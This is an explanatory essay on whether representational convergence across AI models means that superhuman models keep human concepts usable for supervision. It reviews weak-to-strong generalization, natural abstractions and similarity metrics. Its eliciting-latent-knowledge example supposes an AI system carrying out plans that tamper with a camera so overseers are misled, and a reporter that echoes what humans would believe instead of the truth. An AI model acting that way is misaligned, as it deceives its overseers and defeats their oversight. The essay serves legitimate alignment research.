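# Whether representational convergence across AI models implies that superhuman models share concepts humans can label

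## The question and the argument behind it

Representational convergence is the claim that artificial neural networks, programs that learn from data by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights, represent the same inputs in more similar ways as they become more capable. The claim matters to AI safety because human supervision has limits. Developers steer current models largely through human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training reinforces whatever they rate highly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this works only while the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Their example is an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code, which humans cannot reliably check for safety or faithfulness to the user's request.

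One possible solution is to use concepts inside the model. If a model that surpasses people still has the concept they mean by "safe to run", they could identify it using small programs they understand, then have the model apply it to the large program they don't. Convergence is a reason to expect the model to have this concept. If capable systems tend towards the same way of representing the world, and human minds represent it that way too, a superhuman model should have human concepts among its own.

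### What it means for a model to have a concept

When a network that has learned to sort photographs processes a picture of a dog in a park, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, the activations of that layer's units (or "neurons"). That list is the layer's representation of the picture. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function *f* that assigns to every input *x* a vector *f(x)* of *n* numbers. Two networks' units have no common order, so their lists can't be meaningfully compared number by number. Researchers usually compare which pictures each network places close together instead.

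A feature is a unit, or a direction in the space of activations, that responds to one recognisable property of the input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog heads whichever way they face, and units in an earlier layer that respond to curves at particular angles. The definition includes directions because a single unit often responds to several unrelated properties. One unit in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Another layer has a unit that responds specifically to cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mostly respond to dogs. A direction *w* is a weighted combination of units, so it can pick up a property that no single unit isolates. The strength of the feature in picture *x* is the inner product *w · f(x)*.

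A probe tests for such a direction. To build one, a researcher keeps the network's weights fixed, records *f(x)* for a set of photographs, asks people to label whether each one contains a dog, and fits a simple classifier to predict the labels from the recorded activations. The classifier is usually logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a dog as *σ(w · f(x) + b)*, where *b* is a constant and *σ* maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the probe does well on new photographs, the network represents "dog" in a form that a simple classifier can detect.

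For this question, a model has a concept only if the concept is easy to read from the model's internals. The alignment researcher John Wentworth illustrates this with trees in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest contains everything there is to know about trees, but no simple part of it corresponds to "tree", and somebody would still have to specify which molecules count. Many trained networks have a single unit or direction that responds to trees, which a supervisor could use.

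"Dog" is also a human-labelable concept, meaning that people can reliably mark, without the model's help, whether it is present in an example. Whether they can depends on the example as much as on the concept. For instance, a programmer can label "does what the user asked" for ten lines of code but not for a million.

If the photograph network learned to predict from a single picture which dogs will go lame within a year, and did this better than any vet, it would be superhuman in that domain. A model is superhuman in a domain when it performs the domain's task better than the best people do, even if it performs badly at everything else. People looking at the picture could not label "will go lame", though they could still label "dog", "old" and "overweight".

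### Drawing out what is already there

No broadly superhuman model existed when Burns and colleagues studied how humans might supervise one, so they used a small language model supervising a much larger one as a stand-in. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. The large model consistently outperformed its supervisor, a result they call weak-to-strong generalization. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of the far weaker GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy it reaches when trained on correct labels. Models recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

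It is not obvious why this should happen, since the large model could simply have learned to reproduce its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write complicated code should already represent whether the code does what the user wanted. On this elicitation reading, the weak labels don't need to add new knowledge, only to "elicit what the strong model already knows". Among the distinctions the model already draws, the intended one may fit the labels well enough for training to settle on it, even if some labels are wrong. Theorists are still developing this idea. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats the effect as the elicitation of features from latent knowledge.

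On this reading, if a superhuman model already represents the concept that people want, flawed labels on easy cases may be enough to draw it out. Otherwise, training must construct the concept from the labels, and there is little reason to expect the result to be right in the cases that the labellers could not judge.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the need with a diamond in a vault. An AI system guards the diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan of action, and it carries out plans whose predicted footage people like. Some plans would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look fine. But to predict that footage correctly, the system must somehow have tracked the tampering. The owners want the system to tell them whether the diamond is still there. In the hopeful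 case, the answer is a simple function of the system's variables. If the system stores what sits at each position (*x*, *y*, *z*), a short search finds the diamond and returns "in the vault" or "out of the country". *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, identifies learning such a map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. If convergence extends to human concepts, it would keep this map simple.

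### The argument in six steps

The optimistic argument draws on three ideas with separate origins. Universality is the claim that separately trained models learn the same features. It goes back at least to *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), which compared image classifiers that had started from different random weights and found near-perfect counterparts for some units and none for others. Olah and colleagues later made universality one of their three "speculative claims" about neural networks. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), is the claim that the world has compact summaries which many kinds of mind will find and which human concepts track. The Platonic representation hypothesis is the conjecture of Huh and colleagues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They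 named it after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things.

Put together, these ideas yield the following argument.

1. Capable models represent inputs alike, and more so as they improve. Huh and colleagues report this trend among vision models, and also between vision models and language models. Part of their explanation is that every additional task rules out some representations, so that fewer are adequate for many tasks than for a few.

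2. The likeness comes from the world, and not merely from shared data and design. Huh and colleagues keep this apart from the observation that strong models are alike, which they call the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's happy families. Their own hypothesis adds that the common representation reflects the reality behind the data. A photograph and its caption are, on this view, two projections of the same events, and a model of either recovers something of the events. They concede a limit: touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, so models that learn from different senses may never match completely.

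3. The likeness extends to individual concepts. Two networks could agree about which photographs resemble one another and still have no matching direction for "dog". Universality closes that gap if it holds. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four different image classifiers, but they describe their evidence as anecdotal, and it concerns simple visual features.

4. Human concepts are among those on which capable predictors settle. Wentworth calls this human-compatibility. His reasoning starts from the fact that most detail about a thing makes no difference at a distance. A gear consists of countless jostling atoms, yet its angle of rotation is all that anyone needs to predict the rest of the gearbox. A predictor with limited capacity cannot carry every atom along, so it will rely on summaries, and the hypothesis is that the useful summaries are the things people already think and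 talk about: trees, cars, other people.

5. This stays true past human competence. The step says that a model which overtakes people adds to their concepts or refines them without discarding them. It needs its own support. Wentworth's appeal to limited capacity is, in his own phrasing, for the foreseeable future, and a system with vastly more capacity would have less need of summaries. Burns and colleagues raise a related worry about their experiments: their models had probably met many of the test tasks in human writing, at least indirectly, whereas superhuman knowledge may never appear in any training text.

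6. Human labels can pick out a concept that the model has. In the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one participant argued that natural concepts are roughly discrete, with no near-duplicates crowding around each one. That would explain how one person learns what another means by "snow" from a handful of examples, provided that both already have the concept. The trouble is that a capable model may also represent "what a human would say", and this fits human labels at least as well as the truth does. In the vault, a reporter that states the facts and a reporter that imitates the owners' judgment give identical answers in every case that the owners judge correctly.

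Wentworth himself is far from confident that the whole route would work. In *Alignment By Default*, he considered human values, a very demanding concept, and gave about a 70 per cent chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of it. If they do, he put the chance that training on noisy human data would pick out that representation at 10 to 20 per cent. The data would have to be good enough to single out human values but too poor for the system to learn the quirks of the people who produced it.

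### Retention and coverage

Most of the six-step argument concerns whether a superhuman model retains the human concepts needed to supervise it, which is a narrower question than whether people will understand the model. In the vault example, suppose that the guarding system has a clean direction for "the diamond is in the room", and that a probe reads it accurately even when the camera footage is misleading. Then the retention claim holds for this question. Suppose also that the theft the system foresees exploits a physical effect that no human science has a concept for. Then the coverage claim fails, because human concepts are not enough to describe what the model knows and acts on.

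Retention would be useful even without coverage. Christiano and colleagues observe that evaluators who learn that the footage is false can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works. They would be worse off if the plan caused a kind of harm that none of their questions addressed. Coverage can also hold without retention. A system that tracked the contents of every cubic millimetre of the building might act only on things that people could in principle describe, yet have no ready variable for "stolen".

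Steps 1 to 3 concern the likeness between models, its origin in the world and its extension to single concepts. Because none of these steps is about people, they support retention only through step 4, which places human concepts among those that models share. Step 5 extends retention to superhuman models, where supervision needs it. Step 6 assumes retention and supports the further claim that people can use it.

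A strong version of step 4 would support coverage. Wentworth states the hypothesis in this form, writing that the world's low-dimensional summaries are "exactly" the concepts that people typically use. If that is true, and also holds beyond human competence, a model that settled on those summaries would have no concepts foreign to people. In the weaker version, human concepts are only some of the summaries, so a model could also have concepts that people lack. Another participant in the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* noted that some ancient cultures had no concept of the number zero, which seems natural now, and suggested that people today may similarly lack abstractions that a superintelligent system would find natural.

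## How similarity between models is measured and what the measurements show

The six-step argument begins with the claim that capable models represent the same inputs in similar ways, and that the similarity grows as they improve. To test this, researchers need a way to score how similar two models are when their lists of activations differ in length and order. Different scores give different answers, and in 2026 much of the debate over convergence was about which score to use and how to correct it for similarity that arises by chance.

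### Kernels, neighbours and CKA

The usual starting point is a table of similarities. For *n* inputs, a model's kernel is the *n*-by-*n* table whose entry for inputs *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* is the inner product of their representations:

*K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)*

Researchers often scale each representation to length one before computing the table. An entry is then 1 if the model represents two inputs identically, and lower the further apart the representations are. Shuffling a model's units or rotating its activation space doesn't change the table, and the table's size depends only on the number of inputs. Researchers can therefore compare the tables of any two models, even a vision model and a language model, provided that every image has a caption. They compute one table from the vision model's representations of the images and the other from the language model's representations of the captions.

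Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the highest entries in each row. For each input *i*, let *N₁(i)* be the *k* other inputs nearest to it in one model and *N₂(i)* the *k* nearest in the other. The overlap is the average share of neighbours that appear in both sets:

*overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k*

For example, suppose a vision model and a language model each represent six pictures as points on a line. The vision model puts the wolf at 0, the dog at 1, the cat at 3, the car at 10, the van at 11 and the bus at 13. The language model, working from captions, puts the wolf at 0, the cat at 5, the dog at 6, the car at 9, the van at 11 and the bus at 14, perhaps because captions often mention pets and family cars together. With *k* = 2, each picture's two nearest neighbours are as follows.

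| Picture | Two nearest in the vision model | Two nearest in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | dog, cat | cat, dog | 2 |
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, car | 1 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, car | 1 |
| Car | van, bus | van, dog | 1 |
| Van | car, bus | car, bus | 2 |
| Bus | van, car | van, car | 2 |

Nine of the twelve neighbours match, so the overlap is 0.75. It is this high partly because each picture's two neighbours come from only five candidates. A language model that arranged the pictures at random would score 2/5, or 0.4, on average. In general, the chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1).

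Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the whole table. To centre a kernel, researchers subtract from each entry the average of its row and the average of its column, then add back the average of the entire table. If *K̄* and *L̄* are the centred kernels of two models, then

*CKA = Σᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ²)*

The result is 1 when the centred tables are proportional and 0 when they are uncorrelated. Every pair of inputs contributes to it, including pairs of very dissimilar inputs.

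Neighbour overlap and CKA can give very different scores for the same two models. Suppose one model places pictures of a dog and a wolf at 0 and 1 on a line, a car and a van at 10 and 11, and an apple and a pear at 20 and 21. A second model swaps the animals and the vehicles, so that the car and van are at 0 and 1 and the dog and wolf are at 10 and 11. Every picture keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap at *k* = 1 is perfect. For one-number representations like these, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two sets of positions. It is only about 0.25 here because the models arrange the pairs differently.

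### The original results

Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same type. They switched to neighbour overlap, arguing that CKA is stricter than they needed because the precise similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The reasoning is sensible, but they chose their measure knowing that another had given them little support.

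Their first comparison covered 78 vision models and used 1,000 photographs of scenes from Places-365. They rated each model's competence by how many of 19 image-classification tasks it solved, counting a task as solved if a probe on the model's representations reached at least 80 per cent of the best result among the 78. Models that solved many tasks shared more neighbours with one another than weak models did. Some of the variety among the weak models may have come from their training data, since the set included one untrained network and dozens of small ones, many trained on synthetic images.

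Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models that had learned only from text. They gave the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave the language models the captions. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models should correspond, so they computed the neighbour overlap for every pair of layers across the two models and kept the highest. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. CLIP, a vision model that learned by matching images with captions, had the highest overlap with the language models, but this overlap fell after further training on image classification.

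The highest overlap was only about 0.16. Since *k* was 10, on average 1.6 of an image's ten nearest neighbours were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its caption. This is roughly sixteen times the overlap expected by chance, which is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. More than eight neighbours in ten still differed, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

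*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also compared vision models with one another. On photographs of a thousand kinds of object, the overlaps ranged from 0.48 to 0.68, and the range was nearly the same on the Wikipedia images. The highest overlap between a vision model and a language model was therefore about a quarter to a third of the typical overlap between two vision models. Noise in the method can't account for most of that difference, because it would affect the vision pairs too. Thin captions explain some of it, since Huh and colleagues found that overlap rose when the captions described the images in more detail.

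### Correcting for width and depth

A larger model can score higher on similarity measures for reasons unrelated to what it has learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two such reasons, the model's width (the number of units in a layer) and its depth (the number of layers).

CKA overstates the similarity of wide models. Suppose that two models represent inputs by unrelated random vectors. In a space with many dimensions, two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular, so their inner product is close to zero. Each model's kernel then has large entries on the diagonal, which compares each input with itself, and entries close to zero elsewhere. The two kernels therefore look alike even though the models are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, CKA tends to 1 as width grows, even if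 the models share only a weak signal. The chance level is roughly proportional to *d*/*n*, where *d* is the width and *n* the number of inputs. In the comparison of vision and language models, this ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8, which greatly inflated the scores of wide models. Neighbour overlap largely avoids the problem because its chance level, *k*/(*n* − 1), doesn't depend on width.

When researchers score two models by their most similar pair of layers, depth inflates the score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 144, so deeper models tend to look more alike.

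Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how well the same two models score when the pairing of images and captions is meaningless:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, *T*.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random partner, using the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Compute all the scores again and keep the highest. This is a score that models of exactly this width and depth can reach by chance.
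4. Repeat the shuffle several hundred times and find the threshold *τ* that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed.
5. Report (*T* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or zero if *T* is below the threshold.

For example, if two models had a CKA of 0.6 and the threshold were 0.5, the calibrated score would be 0.2. A CKA of 1 stays at 1.

They applied this procedure to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the families that Huh and colleagues had studied. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a version of CKA that already corrects for small samples, the correlation fell from 0.65 to about zero. The correlation for neighbour overlap barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

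These correlations measure how consistently similarity rises with capability, not how similar the models are. After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, but the evidence that the overall arrangement of models' representations becomes more similar as they improve was weaker.

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models place neighbouring inputs at similar distances. They used a form of CKA that gives weight only to inputs that are very close together, and after calibration most model pairs scored no better than chance. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how near those neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and present it as a weaker form of the Platonic one. The same overall geometry would guarantee the same neighbours, but the toy example with the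 swapped animals and vehicles shows that the reverse doesn't follow.

### Larger collections of images

Even after calibration, two models may pick the same nearest neighbour because a small dataset gives neither a better option. Among 1,024 assorted Wikipedia images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, or something unrelated if there are no other vehicles. In a collection of millions, a vision model might match the car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car, so their choices differ even though both are reasonable.

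Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping the original 1,024 images as queries and searching for their neighbours in much larger collections: a million Wikipedia pairs, then 15 million captioned images from the web. The overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at *k* = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at *k* = 1. The chance level also falls as a collection grows, and 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance. But two identical representations would have the same neighbours in a collection of any size, and pairs of vision models or pairs of language models came much closer to this, with overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

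Poor captions don't fully explain the loss. When Koepke and colleagues had another AI model write descriptions of about 500 words each for a million images, the overlap was higher but still fell as the collection grew. They found the same pattern with other pairs of models, and when they searched again for the best layers at each size.

The overlap between vision and language held steady when *k* grew with the collection, so that the neighbours always made up the nearest 1 per cent of images. The original experiment used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is already about 1 per cent, so it had measured agreement about broad groups of images. Likewise, in the million-image collection, better language models no longer matched the vision model more closely at *k* = 10, but they did when *k* covered 1 per cent of the images.

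Even the coarse trend may be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, including newer and stronger ones. When they ranked the models on tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer ones departed so far from the line suggested by Huh and colleagues' models that a constant would have predicted their overlap better. The trend did partly continue on two easier measures of language ability, which recent models have nearly saturated. Nearly all of this evidence comes from pairing stronger language models with a fixed set of vision models, so overlap might rise further if both improved together.

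Koepke and colleagues tested what the models do share using ImageNet, whose photographs are labelled with a thousand classes. They compared how two models rank all pairs of images by distance. On this measure, agreement between vision and language models was 51 to 58 per cent as high as agreement between vision models. When they averaged the images in each class into a single point, the correlation between vision and language models rose to 0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Vision and language models therefore arrange categories in much the same way, though not identically.

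Koepke and colleagues found that, among images of a single class, agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85 per cent as high as agreement between vision models. The two kinds of model evidently share some finer distinctions, although the paper describes their shared structure as coarse.

### Neighbours, spanning trees and distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure based on neighbours with global measures based on distances or similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changes two things at once. The difference in results might come from measuring local rather than global structure, or from measuring which inputs are related rather than how far apart they are.

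Separating these possibilities requires a global measure that ignores exact distances. One such measure compares the two models' minimum spanning trees. A model's tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. For *n* inputs, each tree has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of these that appear in both trees. Across the same 204 pairs of vision and language models, this score generally rose with capability after calibration, much as neighbour overlap did.

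They then made both scores stricter by reducing the credit for a shared neighbour or link when the two models gave it different lengths. At a moderate setting, where a mismatch of about 10 per cent removed roughly two-thirds of a link's credit, the neighbour score fell to 39 per cent of its original level and the tree score to 35 per cent. Any stricter rule must lower the scores, so the more informative result is that the upward trend with capability also flattened as the rule became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs belong together, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them.

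Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies reach different conclusions partly because they apply tests of different strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it must also pass the other. Simplified, and with the strongest first, their ordering runs:

- the two models give the same distance for every pair of inputs;
- the distances match after rescaling, which is what a CKA of 1 requires;
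- the distances come in the same order, from shortest to longest;
- each input ranks all the other inputs in the same order of nearness;
- each input has the same *k* nearest neighbours, which is what an overlap of 1 requires.

Squaring every distance would preserve their order, and therefore the neighbours, but could lower CKA. If two models order all distances the same way, their spanning trees also match, but neither the tree nor the neighbour sets determine the other. In its idealised form, the Platonic hypothesis claims that models converge on the same similarities between items, but Huh and colleagues' main evidence is overlap between nearest neighbours, which is a weaker kind of match.

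Shi and colleagues also re-examined the measurements and found that the spanning tree adds less than it appears to. The tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of those that two models shared in the comparisons. The remaining links, which carry the global information, matched more often than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues did not establish that they match more often in larger models. This considerably weakens You and colleagues' case for global convergence.

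Shi and colleagues argue that a fixed *k* picks out ever closer neighbours as a collection grows, so at least part of the fall in overlap comes from testing the models at a finer scale. In their tests on sets of up to 16,384 images, each doubling of the set cut the overlap between vision and language models by about a third, whereas unrelated representations would have lost half. Pairs of vision models lost about 14 per cent, and copies of one language model that differed only in their random starting point lost less than 1 per cent. The scale does change, but this doesn't remove Koepke and colleagues' main finding, because overlap still falls much faster between vision and language models than between two vision models.

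Shi and colleagues' most important objection concerns CKA scores that are calibrated after searching all the layers for the best match. The layers with the highest chance level tend to set the threshold. If that level grows faster with model size than the models' actual CKA, calibration can erase or reverse a genuine rise. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correlation between CKA and size went from 0.68 before calibration to −0.85 afterwards. In the Pythia family it hardly changed, at 0.93 and 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, either in the middle of each model or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

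Some of Shi and colleagues' results count against convergence. Language models often have a few units with extreme values, which Huh and colleagues had clipped before comparing models. Without the clipping, the trends at the middle layer of one language-model family reversed on both neighbour overlap and CKA, so that larger models were less similar to vision models. Shi and colleagues also checked whether vision and language models might order the distances between inputs in the same way but on differently stretched scales. Allowing for any such stretch explained almost none of the mismatch that remained after a simple linear adjustment, so the models differ in which inputs they place closer together as well as in scale.

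### From shared neighbours to shared concepts

The best-supported finding is that vision models and language models share far more neighbours than chance would produce, even when they have learned from different kinds of data. The effect remains after calibration, and for broad groups it holds in collections of very different sizes. The evidence that similarity grows with capability is weaker. That trend holds for the models and methods that Huh and colleagues used, but it levels off among newer language models on harder tests, and in at least one family it depends on how researchers treat extreme values. Nobody has yet shown that models are converging on the same distances. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of step 1, in which capable models group the world in broadly similar ways.

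Supervision needs directions for particular concepts, and shared neighbours don't guarantee them. In the toy example with the swapped groups, the first model puts the animals at 0 and 1 and everything else at 10 or above, so a probe can find the animals with a cut-off at 5. The second model puts the animals at 10 and 11, between the vehicles and the fruit. A logistic-regression probe on a single number has an output that can only rise or only fall along the line, so the probe can't separate the animals from both other groups, even though the two models have identical nearest neighbours. Real models have thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room for a suitable direction, but neighbour overlap alone can't show that one exists.

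Agreement at the top of Shi and colleagues' list would be much more useful. If two models had the same kernel for all inputs, one model's representations would be a rotation or reflection of the other's. Every direction in the first model would then match a direction in the second that gave the same value for each input, and a probe for "dog" could be transferred between them without losing accuracy. The similarity measured so far falls well short of this.

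Two models can share concepts and still have a low overlap, because an input's neighbours depend on all its properties at once. The vision model that matches a car by pose and the language model that matches it by make may both have a clear direction for "car", and possibly for pose and make as well, but weight these properties differently. The figure of 0.16 therefore doesn't estimate the proportion of concepts two models share.

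A high similarity score is also weak evidence that two models share any particular concept. On ImageNet, Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between vision and language models was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three directions along which each model's representations varied most. Agreement fell to 0.55 when they restored the other directions, although those held structure that models of the same kind ordered consistently. A concept such as "the camera has been tampered with" might affect few inputs and account for little of the variation among them. Two models could then score well on overall similarity whether or not both represented it.

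## Whether models converge on the world or on human records of it

Step 2 is the claim that capable models are similar because they model the same world, not merely because they share data and designs. But most of the models compared so far learned from human-written text and photographs taken by people, so their similarity could come from those records. The distinction matters most for superhuman models, because similarity that comes only from human records may fade once a system learns mainly from experiments, simulations or its own trial and error, while similarity that comes from the world has a reason to last.

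### Three pressures towards the same representation

Huh and colleagues propose that training on many tasks, greater model capacity and a bias towards simple solutions all push models towards the same representation. They argue that each training example adds a constraint on the representation. Predicting the next word across much of the internet amounts to a huge number of tasks, so few representations should work for all of them.

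The capacity argument supposes that each training objective has a best possible representation. A small network may be unable to compute it, and two small networks will then learn different approximations. Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to be able to compute the best representation, even if their designs differ.

Capacity alone could also make models diverge, because a network with billions of weights can fit the same data in many ways. But training favours simple fits, partly because developers penalise large weights and partly for reasons that apply even without that penalty. Huh and colleagues suggest that this bias grows with the size of the network, which would again narrow the range of likely fits.

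The three pressures toward convergence would apply equally to models of human records. Two large networks that learned to predict the same encyclopedia could converge on a representation of the encyclopedia, including its errors. Huh and colleagues argue that models converge on the world itself because broad enough data force a model to capture the process that produced the data, which may be simple if the laws of nature are. They limit the claim to systems that must do well on many tasks. A single-purpose system, such as one that keeps a car in its lane, may do better with shortcuts that reflect little of the world.

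*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) adds that the three pressures explain why similarity might grow, but not why models share any structure at all. To explain that shared structure, Huh and colleagues would have to rely on a mathematical result about an idealised world.

### The result for an idealised world

The result concerns contrastive learners, networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together. It assumes an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events, each of which can be observed in several media, for example as a picture or as a word. Observation loses no information, because no two events share a picture or a word.

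The network is trained on pairs of observations. Both observations in a positive pair come from the same short stretch of time, while those in a negative pair each come from a random point in the sequence. The network must distinguish positive from negative pairs using only the inner product of the two observations' representations.

Let *P(a, b)* be the probability that a positive pair consists of *a* and then *b*, and let *P(a)* and *P(b)* be the probabilities of drawing each one at random. The pair turns up among positive pairs at the rate *P(a, b)* and among negative pairs at the rate *P(a)P(b)*. The best possible judgement depends only on the ratio of these rates, and training pushes the inner product towards its logarithm:

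*f(a) · f(b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant*

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of *a* and *b*. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, zero if equally often, and negative if less often. The constant depends on the mix of positive and negative pairs.

For example, suppose a world has only four events, each with a probability of 0.25: a marsh, a crane (the bird), a crane (the machine) and a building site. If *P*(marsh, bird) is 0.2, the PMI is ln(0.2 / 0.0625) = ln 3.2, or about 1.16. If one network learns from pictures of these events and another learns from words for them, the marsh and the bird occur together at the same rate in both sets of training data. Training therefore pushes both networks toward the same table of PMI values. If both reach it, their kernels differ only by a constant, which cancels when distances are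 computed, so every distance is the same in both networks. This is the strongest kind of match in Shi and colleagues' ordering.

But inner products can't reproduce every table. In this example a marsh appears beside a bird far more often than beside another marsh, and no set of vectors can match that exactly. Huh and colleagues prove that an exact match exists if the world is smooth enough, which roughly means that events tend to recur close to themselves and that other pairs have similar PMIs. They expect models to converge even without an exact match. That seems likely, since two networks approximating the same table have the same target, but the proof doesn't cover this case.

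"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also tests the idea on colours. The researchers calculated how often pairs of colours occurred within four pixels of each other in a set of small photographs, and placed colours with high pointwise mutual information (PMI) close together. They then arranged 20 colours by how language models represented their names. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard map of how similar colours look to people, so text and pixels can evidently carry the same structure. But colour names reflect human vision, and cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes do, so this experiment can't show whether models converge on the world or on human records of it.

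### What descriptions leave out

Real captions lose information. Suppose they use one word, "crane", for both the bird and the machine, so that the word has a probability of 0.5. If *P*(marsh, machine) is 0.01, the joint probability of "marsh" followed by "crane" is 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.21. Their PMI is ln(0.21 / 0.125) = ln 1.68, or about 0.52. If the building site is paired with the machine as often as the marsh is with the bird, the full table is as follows.

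| Pair | PMI in pictures | PMI in words |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh and bird | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Marsh and machine | −1.83 | 0.52 |
| Building site and machine | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Building site and bird | −1.83 | 0.52 |

A network that learns from these words will place "crane" equally close to "marsh" and "building site" and lose the distinction between the bird and the machine.

Actual language models read whole passages, so they can usually tell from context which crane the writer meant, but they can't recover a distinction that leaves no trace in the text. If a photograph shows an early sign of lameness that no vet has ever noticed, the captions will be the same for dogs with and without it. Photographs also omit information that text can carry, such as the meaning of "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues therefore suggest that a model with poorer data can match a model with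 richer data only up to a limit, set by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity.

This limit is partly helpful when models learn from human descriptions, because whatever a language model and a vision model share must be something that people put into words, at least indirectly. Human concepts are therefore likely to be part of what they share. The derivation gives less reason to expect this of a system that learns from richer data. In the picture column, the bird and the machine are unrelated, and nothing in the pictures would lead a network trained on them to represent the two close together. The human category "crane" may then have no simple direction, even though the network represents both of its members. Human categories that follow patterns of co-occurrence in the world are more likely to survive the move to richer data than categories that exist because of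 how people name things.

### Other explanations for the similarity

Ramidi and Scharp accept that models trained on different media share a structure, but argue that it comes from human experience. In one of their examples, the word "dragon" lies close to "serpent" and "monster" in a model of English, and the Portuguese word has the equivalent neighbours in a model of Portuguese. Pictures of dragons also lie close to pictures of serpents and monsters. Dragons don't exist, so this agreement must come from the stories and pictures that people make.

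Models trained on human records can still learn about the world. Ramidi and Scharp point out that words such as "mountain", "trail" and "camping" occur together because people encounter those things together. Patterns in the world cause patterns in experience, which cause patterns in text and images. A model can therefore learn about real things through human records, but it also learns about fictional things such as dragons and misses whatever nobody noticed.

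The dispute is partly about what the Platonic hypothesis claims. Ramidi and Scharp reject the idea that the shared structure reflects the fundamental level of reality. Huh and colleagues claim only, in their formal argument, that the structure reflects the statistics of the events that generate the data. If a defender counted the writing of dragon stories among those events, convergence on the world would include convergence on human records. Such convergence would give no reason to expect the same concepts in a system that learned without those records.

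Shared design could also partly explain the similarity that Huh and colleagues found between vision models and language models. The models they compared across the two media were all transformers, a type of network that combines each part of the input with information from other parts, using learned "attention" weights to determine how much to take from each.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied how the design of a vision model affects the similarity of networks that predict what will happen next in simulated environments, such as a maze or a table with a rope on it. The predictors shared an architecture and a task, but each received its images through a different vision model with fixed weights. Predictors that used transformer-based vision models generally became more similar during training. One that used a ResNet, an older design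 that scans an image with small filters, remained very different from the others.

This suggests that models can converge when they share a task, but that a difference in design can prevent this. The ResNet-based predictor was also the worst at planning in most of the environments. On one pushing task, it succeeded in 26 per cent of attempts, compared with 90 per cent for the reference model. Its low similarity could therefore result from low competence, as the Platonic hypothesis would predict.

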